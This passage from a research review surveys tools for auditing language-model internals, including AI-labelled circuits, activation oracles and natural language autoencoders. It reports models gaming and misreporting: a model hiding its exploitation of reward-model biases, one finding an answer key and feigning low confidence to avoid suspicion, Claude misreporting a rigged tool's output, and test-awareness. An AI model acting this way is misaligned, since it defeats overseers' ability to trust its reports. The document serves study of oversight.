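Some of the tidiness comes from the instructions, which require GPT-5 mini to discard nearly all supernodes that describe grammar. Yet at least three of the 15 reference prompts depend on grammar, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are". GPT-5 mini must also drop any supernode with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer. This second rule makes a graph much easier to read, but it is a bad rule for an auditor. If a coding assistant had a feature that recognised tests, the feature might look irrelevant to an ordinary request for code, and the instructions would then require GPT-5 mini to discard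 it.

### Describing what each group does

A high score on the feature test shows that a supernode's features belong together, but not that its label explains the computation. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems to see if its labels would reveal anything like the two parallel paths that Anthropic had found in Claude. Of 1,885 supernode labels, 12 referred to a step in the arithmetic. About 65% named something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and another 29% amounted to "say a number". Some were irrelevant, such as "year digits" and "digits and currency". The supernodes still scored 87% on the feature test.

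ADAG's labels for addition are more informative, such as "sums near 42", "correct even sums" and "first operand 13". The target models and their units differ, but the main reason is probably that ADAG's explainer is given what each supernode did on thousands of sums, whereas GPT-5 mini is given passages of ordinary text in which the same features were active.

ADAG uses a small model trained for the purpose to describe a supernode's input effects, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe its output effects. As in the 2023 method, a simulator then predicts the effects from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true effects. ADAG keeps the highest-scoring description from several attempts, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, condenses the input and output descriptions into a short label.

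Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight supernodes that people had put together for the Dallas question. The AI's average score was about the same as the expert's on input effects (0.77 to 0.78) and much higher on output effects (0.81 to 0.65). The AI had an advantage because it made 20 attempts at each description and only the highest-scoring one counted. Even so, the expert described the inputs to the "say Austin" supernode much better (0.67 to the AI's 0.44).

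Some of the raw descriptions are close to nonsense. One for a supernode about Iowa refers to "Rapids" "in relation to NYC", and another begins with "mustacheardownloader". The short labels are usually better, but they can also mislead. When Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, one supernode got the label "Sacramento S-capitals". The researchers recognised it as a general supernode for capitals, and switching it off cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. Someone searching the labels for the cause of "Austin" would have had no reason to look at that supernode.

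### Testing the description by intervention

Once the supernodes exist, ADAG automatically switches each one off or doubles it and records what happens. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. With the "Dallas Texas" supernode switched off, that fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without the supernode for the first words of capital cities, the model answered "Texas". These effects match the supernodes' labels and earlier analysis done by hand.

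Most supernodes have much smaller effects. For 18 + 24, the model kept answering 42 whichever supernode the program switched off or doubled. A label can still be right when the answer doesn't change. For example, when the program switched off the supernode labeled "correct even operand sums", the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 rose from almost nothing to 2.8% and 1.5%.

In a harder case, an impatient user with five leftover pills can't remember which to take next, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for more than 150 rewordings of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 supernodes and intervened on them while Llama answered the original prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 50 replies for each intervention. Without intervention, 28% of replies were harmful.

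| Supernode label | Harmful replies when switched off | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

"Pills safety redirect" behaves as its label suggests. The supernode that responds to the word "ridiculous", which the user applies to the model's earlier advice, was an important cause of the harmful replies, which helps explain why the prompt works. But switching off "medication safety deflection" stopped the harmful advice completely, although the label sounds protective, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful advice. A developer who relied on those two labels to decide what to suppress would have made the wrong choice both times. Arora and colleagues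 concluded that "urgent medication reminders" seems to handle following instructions in general, so people still had to work out what the result meant.

AI agents are starting to design and interpret such tests themselves. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 circuits in small artificial transformers, with 163 parts whose roles the researchers already knew. For each part, the agent examined the activations, proposed a hypothesis about its role, wrote code for an intervention that could disprove the hypothesis, and decided whether the result supported it. The agent could try up to three hypotheses per part.

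| Language model behind the agent | Circuits whose task it identified | Score for describing parts (0 to 1) | Quality of planned tests (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.59 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0.58 | 1.24 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.46 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25% | 0.25 | 0.71 | 62% |

The agents were better at saying what a whole circuit does than at explaining its parts. The three commercial models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and most failures came later, during testing. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code crashed. Newer models may well avoid such crashes.

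Errors of interpretation could be harder to fix. Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight parts correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had explained the artificial circuits best, got one right and seven wrong because it often mistook activity that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. One circuit isn't enough to rank the models, but it shows that success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to naturally trained models.

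Agents also skip testing when it isn't required. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the artificial circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the overall task in 77% of cases, as often as their own system did. But it intervened on the model in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the model in the other four. Its final explanations could be right whether or not it had tested them, so a reader would have to check the record of its work to find out if it had.

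Other systems also treat intervention as optional. By default, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent ranks descriptions without using interventions. It did intervene in one safety demonstration, on a feature it had found by comparing prompts about explosives with harmless ones. Suppressing the feature made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but the model still refused an unrelated illegal one.

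### From 1,000 graphs to two

Cheap AI annotation lets researchers look for interesting circuits without knowing in advance what they are. Patel and colleagues collected 1,000 short extracts from Wikipedia, each cut off mid-sentence, and had GPT-5 mini annotate a graph for each. GPT-5.4 then rated every graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, such as whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept, several competing answers or an unexpected mechanism. The researchers used the ratings to pick ten graphs to read themselves, and found two of them interesting.

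One graph was for a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that it was planning ahead. That is plausible, but they did not report an intervention to test it, and the river features might reflect the usual meaning of "North Fork". The other graph was for a sentence about a film that won an Academy Award for "Best". Supernodes for several award categories were active at once, so the model seemed to be representing several possible endings in parallel.

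Annotating all 1,000 graphs at 5 cents each would cost about $50, plus the price of GPT-5.4's ratings. A researcher working by hand, at one to two hours per graph, would need six months to a year of full-time work. The search therefore saves months of work, even if it finds only two graphs worth discussing.

The filter saves time because people don't look at the other 990 graphs, but the experiment doesn't show what was in them. Finding two interesting graphs out of ten measures how well the filter avoids wasting people's time, not how many interesting graphs it misses. Researchers could estimate that number by reading a random sample of the rejects. If they read 100 and found nothing interesting, they could be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the rejected graphs were interesting, which could still mean almost 30 graphs.

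Mistakes at one step also carry over to the next. GPT-5.4 rated the graphs from the names of their supernodes and a sample of feature labels, so it could not detect anything that GPT-5 mini had mislabelled or thrown away. It would rate an addition graph with supernodes called "plus sign" and "digit tokens" as uninteresting, even if the underlying mechanism were interesting.

The choice of extracts had a large effect too. Patel and colleagues kept only those where the model's top prediction matched the real next word, so the search could not find any of the model's mistakes. They also left out predictions made with more than 80% confidence. These are sensible choices for a demonstration, but a search for dangerous behaviour would have to include both mistakes and high-confidence predictions.

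### How large are the models?

The open search used Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando worked mainly with the same family of models. Most of ADAG's results are for Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues found a cleaner circuit for state capitals in Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, than in Llama. This is mildly encouraging, since one might expect larger models to be messier.

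Some work goes further on individual steps. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in finding circuits automatically in models up to Llama-70B. Its dictionary for that model has 65,536 features, far fewer than the 30 million Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) makes a first attempt at tracing mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest language models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The larger of the two models examined, Qwen3-Coder-Next, has about 80 billion parameters and sends each token to 10 of 512 experts in a layer. The researchers traced 23 short prompts and inspected a handful of the graphs by hand. Features seemed to consist of a few neurons within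 a single expert, which would make such a model easier to index. But in some layers, pruning removed every neuron from the experts, and the researchers could not tell whether the experts were unimportant there or the method was failing.

Qwen3 32B is the largest of these models on which AI carried out every step from tracing to intervention. AI may well have done the same on larger models, especially inside AI companies, which do not publish everything they do. The task for Qwen3 32B was easy to check, because researchers had already worked out by hand how other models answer questions about state capitals.

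## Can an AI answer questions about a model's internals directly?

Labels, supernodes and graphs are parts of an explanation that someone prepares in advance. A person with a question about a model needs only the part relevant to that question, and a tool could produce it on demand. Greenblatt had this in mind when suggesting that the manual might exist only implicitly.

Labelling only the features active on a prompt can take far fewer words than labelling them all. Labelling every feature in Anthropic's largest transcoder would take about 300 million words. A 20-token prompt, with 235 features active per token, activates at most about 4,700 features, whose labels would take 47,000 words. If pruning then removes nine in ten of these features, the remaining labels take fewer than 5,000 words.

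This works best for questions about a particular prompt, such as why the model refused a request. "Would the model ever sabotage a user's code?" is a question about every possible prompt, but a tool that examines one prompt at a time can answer it only for the prompts somebody thinks to try. Building explanations on demand saves a lot of writing, but it doesn't fix the sampling problem that enumerative safety was meant to solve.

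To answer questions about a model's internals, some researchers give an AI agent an explicit map of the model's computation and let it search the map. Others train a language model to take the model's activations as input and reply in words, without a map.

### An agent that searches the graph

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of AI agents to answer plain-language questions about a model, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" The agents find answers by moving through an attribution graph from feature to feature. They need no special training. For each kind of task, the researchers write a "skill", a set of instructions with suitable tools, such as one that strengthens or suppresses a feature.

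One task was to find spurious features in probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, and it can score well by relying on a feature unrelated to what it is meant to detect. For example, a probe for medical advice might respond to bullet points if most of the medical answers in its training data contained them. The agents had to work out from the graph what the probe depended on.

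Another task used models trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The agents had to recover the word from the model's internals. On both tasks, Circuit Oracle roughly matched or beat methods that were designed for that task and did not use the graph.

It is encouraging that one general tool can match several specialised ones, but where the results are only comparable, the graph has not made the answers more accurate. The stronger argument for Circuit Oracle is that other people can open and check the graph behind its answers.

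The graph's faults also affect the agents. Error nodes and frozen attention hide some paths from them, and a misleading label from an automatic method like the one Patel and colleagues built could make them overlook an important supernode.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning (further training) a copy of the model under study.

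To use one, a researcher runs the target model on a text and records its activations at some of the tokens. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle that contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one placeholder token for each recorded activation. Early in the oracle's processing, the program adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

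h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so only v's direction matters. The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt and writes an answer as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. The first asked about instructions given to the target model, such as to talk like a pirate. The second asked yes-or-no questions about a text. The third asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. This third kind needs no human labelling, so it can draw on any amount of text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, took only ten hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

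The oracles learned to do more than these tasks. On the Taboo models, a single question recovered the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Simpler methods that only prompt the model, such as having it complete a message that begins "The secret is", were sometimes competitive. The oracle matched or beat the best of these methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

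In a further test, the researchers taught models made-up facts about 100 fictional people. They recorded activations on a prompt that contained only a person's name, then asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. An untrained copy of an open model scored about 5%, so the oracles were extracting information that was not in the text, though they were wrong most of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles are not trained to express uncertainty and will often answer when their confidence is low.

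### Guessing from nearby words

An oracle can answer correctly without using any information about the target model's reasoning. Much of its training is predicting nearby words, so it may recover the text around an activation and answer from that text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* calls this text inversion and tests for it using the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released.

The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one that lacked a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then took 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appear in the model's working on both versions. The model's internal state at these phrases should differ between versions because a fact is missing from one. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. This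 may be partly because the activations at those words do not record the difference.

Other tests were only a little better. When the target model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, around 10% of the oracle's explanations were both correct and specific. About 5% were left after the researchers removed the cases that an ordinary language model could answer from the preceding text. In a separate sample of 77 answers, almost half were vague or generic, which makes them hard to prove wrong.

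An oracle may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the activations it is given. Qwen models have learned facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they often lie about the protests or refuse to discuss them. The oracle, which started as a copy of Qwen, revealed some of these facts, but it did so more readily when the researchers gave it no activations. Its extra training seems to have weakened the censorship.

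Still, oracles detect some things that are not in the text. When the researchers pushed the target model's activations slightly towards a pirate style, its output hardly changed, and a language model that read the output did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes several improvements, including better conversational training data and activations from several layers at once. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better replacement for the word-prediction task.

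### Natural language autoencoders

Some of the trouble comes from the questions. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question alone. An auditor may also not know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader developed at Anthropic that needs no question.

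A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two modules, both made from copies of the target model. The verbaliser takes one activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A sparse autoencoder also converts an activation into an intermediate form and back, but in an NLA that form is English.

Plain copies of the target model do this badly because they were never trained to treat an activation as a word. So the researchers began with a "warm start", in which they cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at each point to predict what came next. They trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

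Then they trained the two modules together. For each activation, the verbaliser writes a description, and the reconstructor turns it into a rebuilt activation ĥ. The closer ĥ is to the original h, the larger the verbaliser's reward. The reconstructor learns from the same examples to reduce the error, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from the writing style of the warm start. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

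share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs trained on three Claude models.

This score does not require the description to be true or even readable. In some early experiments without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To check whether the final versions used a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

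### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to entirely English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. The same pattern appeared in transcripts with four other languages. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such examples. This is the strongest example in favor of a tool that works without questions, because it is hard to think of a question that would have led an auditor to this discovery.

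The most important finding was that Claude sometimes showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test, the test is poor evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports these signs in 16% of transcripts from an exercise about destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned a test in them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

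These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, independently of the others, this rule would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are much rarer than that, at least on everyday text. The method also flagged two of 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

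Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether they could raise and lower the measurement. Rewriting test prompts to sound more natural tended to lower it, and pushing the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested changed it as expected. They recommend using the figures only to compare one test with another. On a test that gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA's output showed fewer signs of awareness than Claude's own written reasoning, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

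Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that NLAs revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which had accidentally found an answer key. A similar tool for reading activations described the model as planning to report low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious, and the model did give the correct answer with low confidence.

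### A deliberately misaligned model

In those audits, nobody knew the right answer in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training included made-up documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. According to this study, reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

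The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

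This is a real improvement on a hard task, but the agents still failed more than five times out of six. NLAs did not help them find significantly more of the model's odd behaviours. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the Oxford documents, did well by searching for terms like "reward model", and an NLA did not help them further. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the general idea of exploiting reward models.

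The verbaliser may also have got the hidden motive from its own weights rather than from the activation, because both of the NLA's modules started as copies of the misaligned model and already contained knowledge of the fictional study. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters to one who wants to know what the model was computing when it wrote that recipe.

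### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which hardly changes during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a specific source that the passage did not contain. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. So the researchers read descriptions for their themes and give little weight to single statements.

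In the summer of 2026, another group tested how much the warm start matters. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, warm-starting one on normal summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with implausible statements. The two NLAs explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but an AI judge found only 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second one's. The group reports that claims from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA were plausible much more often (64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details), even though that NLA explained less of the variance, 0.61. A good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

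One reason may be that a few correct words, such as the last token, are enough to rebuild much of the activation. Even the descriptions full of nonsense usually quoted the last token correctly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a description rules out false alternatives, using the NLA's own reconstructor to compare each candidate with the real activation. The right description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against fluent alternatives that differed in a single false claim. With 35 comparisons, that is within the range of chance. The test also assumes that the NLA's original descriptions were true, and some probably weren't, which would pull the score towards 50%. Even so, the results suggest that an NLA can identify which conversation an activation came from much better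 than it can get the details right.

Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge can only check claims about the text, so this training may do little for claims about the model's internals, which are the ones an auditor wants.

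Bazzani and Mossing also provide good evidence that the descriptions contain more than the model can report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when working from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But longer training does not reliably improve the descriptions. On some tests, including the historical period test, results got worse after the first 100 rounds even though reconstruction kept improving.

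### No path from activation to sentence

The objection to both kinds of trained reader is that nobody can trace a statement back to its source, because another large neural network turns the activation into the sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the verbaliser might make its own inferences and describe something that is not in the activation.

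Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong standard. Reconstructing an activation from a sentence shows that the sentence contains enough information to pick out the activation, much as a catalogue number picks out a book, but the sentence can still be wrong about what the activation does. They contrast this with the interventions in the Dallas experiment. Swapping in the California features changed the answer to "Sacramento", which probably would not have happened if the explanation had been wrong.

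Researchers can also use NLAs to intervene on a model. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model then switched its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the model tended to choose even numbers because its instructions mentioned a reward for them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often.

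These experiments show that the edited direction affects the model's behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the description could still be wrong. An activation with "even numbers are penalised" added to it may simply act like a prompt containing those words. They raise a similar doubt about test awareness, since an activation that records only that a prompt looks artificial would respond to the same manipulations as one that records a belief about being tested.

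This is a strong objection to treating an NLA's output as a report of what the model thinks, but a weaker one to using NLAs to form suspicions that researchers can check. For example, the descriptions of Claude's language switching led researchers to faulty training data, and they could confirm that the data was faulty without trusting the NLA.

### When an answer looks wrong

Suppose a tool reports that a model refused a request because it classified the user as a child, and the person using the tool doubts this explanation.

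With Circuit Oracle, someone who doubts the answer can search the graph for features related to children. If there are any, they can read the passages that activate those features, follow their connections to the refusal, and suppress them to see whether the model still refuses. The answer may still be wrong, but the mistake will usually be in a specific place, such as a bad label or a missing connection.

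A reader who doubts an activation oracle's answer has few ways to check it. The reader can reword the question and treat a different answer as a warning sign. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their NLAs into question-answering oracles, simple rewording shifted test scores by as much as ten percentage points. The reader can also ask the same question without supplying any activations. If the oracle still gives the same answer, it is probably guessing. Neither check shows what the oracle based its answer on.

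An NLA is somewhere in between. Someone who doubts the claim about children can check whether children also come up at neighbouring tokens, delete the claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, or edit the claim and steer the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the deletion test too noisy to settle individual claims.

| Tool | What a doubter can inspect | What a doubter can change | What nobody can trace |
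|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Oracle | features, their connections, the passages behind each label | any feature in the graph | error nodes, the causes of attention |
| Activation oracle | the question, the chosen tokens and layer | the wording, or whether there are activations at all | how the oracle reached its answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | descriptions at many tokens | any claim in the description | how the verbaliser reached its description |

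Trained readers are particularly weak at answering causal questions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether NLA descriptions revealed which wrong answers the hint had caused. Longer training or a better NLA hardly changed the scores, perhaps because activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Someone who can rerun the model can remove the hint and check whether the answer changes.

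NLAs are also too slow to apply to every activation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text about a single layer. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions needed, but the best length for the stretch depends on what the auditor is looking for. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, longer stretches made it harder to find a Taboo word, which is mostly visible at one point in the reply, but made invented facts easier to find until the stretch became longer than the invented passage.

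Researchers can combine the two designs, using an NLA to suggest what to look for and a graph to check it. Anthropic did this after Claude Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem and a tool that researchers had rigged. The right answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and Claude reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before Claude called the tool and outweighed the feature for the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph evidence they report covers only where the number came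 from, and an auditor would care more about the deception.

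## How can an AI-produced explanation be checked?

Even without intending to mislead, AI explainers often write labels that are too broad, treat correlation as cause and skip experiments they should have run. Deliberate deception would be harder to catch, but even honest errors are hard to find when nobody has time to redo the work. One test is to give an AI explainer circuits that human experts have already explained and see whether it reaches the same conclusions.

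### Six circuits that experts had already explained

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this with six published circuits. Two of the circuits, in different models, perform indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another circuit tracks which object is in which box.

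The researchers gave a list of each circuit's parts to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. For each part, the agent examined where the part directs attention and which words it promotes, proposed several hypotheses, and designed experiments to choose between them. For example, it tested whether a head that picks out the recipient of a gift still works when the sentence is about companies instead of people. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis. Claude then grouped the parts by function, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the experts' descriptions.

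The agent looked competitive with the experts, though it rarely matched them fully. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for an explanation in a single pass, with no chance to follow up. Comparing final answers could not show whether the agent's extra experiments were worthwhile.

Some of the disagreements may have been the experts' fault. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token" head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages, it paid most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. In the box-tracking circuit, the experts had described 40 heads as fetching the right object. On 500 examples, 28 of these heads attended most to the right object less than half the time, and one only 2% of the time. A head can contribute to a task without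 doing it reliably, but an AI that was careful enough not to call these heads "fetchers" would have lost marks.

### Did Claude remember the answers?

Claude may also have known what the experts had found. When the researchers asked about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed many of the heads by layer and number and described what they do. GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit too. Claude's familiarity with the circuit was easy to miss because, during the analysis, it did not mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. Claude did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

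To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the results of its experiments on the IOI circuit. They shuffled each result, for instance by assigning attention weights to the wrong words, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once α rose above 0.7. If Claude were reciting the published answer, even high noise would have made little difference.

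So Claude did use the experiments. Why moderate noise did so little damage is less clear. Claude may have fallen back on memory, or it may have identified the real pattern despite the noise, since a real pattern recurs from prompt to prompt while shuffled values land in different places. The drop at high noise doesn't rule out memory, because Claude could half remember an answer and still abandon it when all the evidence contradicts it.

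A more reliable solution is to use circuits that an AI is unlikely to have read about. Khan and colleagues used artificial circuits that come from small programs, so the right answers do not depend on an expert's judgement. They left out the two IOI circuits in the collection because an agent might remember them.

### Swapping parts that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. For every pair of heads, the researchers swapped each set separately and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They defined the distance between the two heads as the average of the two changes.

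They then scored each way of grouping the heads. Let a be a head's average distance from the others in its group, and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a head is closer to its own group. The table gives averages over all the heads in each circuit. The figures in brackets are for the best of the AI's repeated attempts.

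| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI in Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

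The AI's groups were better than random ones on every circuit but usually worse than the experts'. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts, which suggests the test measures something real. The test could help a researcher choose the best of several runs. But it doesn't evaluate the descriptions, so a well-sorted group of heads with a completely wrong label would still get a high score.

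### Fifty labels, nineteen failures

Labels need a check of their own. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, with labels written by Delphi, a widely used labelling program from the research group EleutherAI. They wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activity, have clear limits, survive attempts to break it, mention any clear effect on the output, and fit into a sentence or two. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed:

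| Type of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | a label that lists tokens and misses the general pattern |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unreadable | 3 | 89 words where 14 would do |

Only two of the labels counted in this 38% failure rate were plainly wrong, and the sample comes from one layer of one small model. The seven labels that missed a feature's role in the output are more worrying, because someone who wanted to change the model's behaviour could pick the wrong feature.

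### Why the human experts scored worst

Automatic scoring should be able to catch bad labels. Delphi uses two main tests. In detection, a language model picks out the passages that match a label. In fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones the label describes. Parkhamchuk and Payne used these tests to compare Delphi with an agent they had built and with human interpretability researchers, who could test their own prompts and amplify features. They also used a third test, but the methods' scores differed little on it.

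| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Features on which they scored best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 1 of 27 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 13 of 27 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 13 of 27 |

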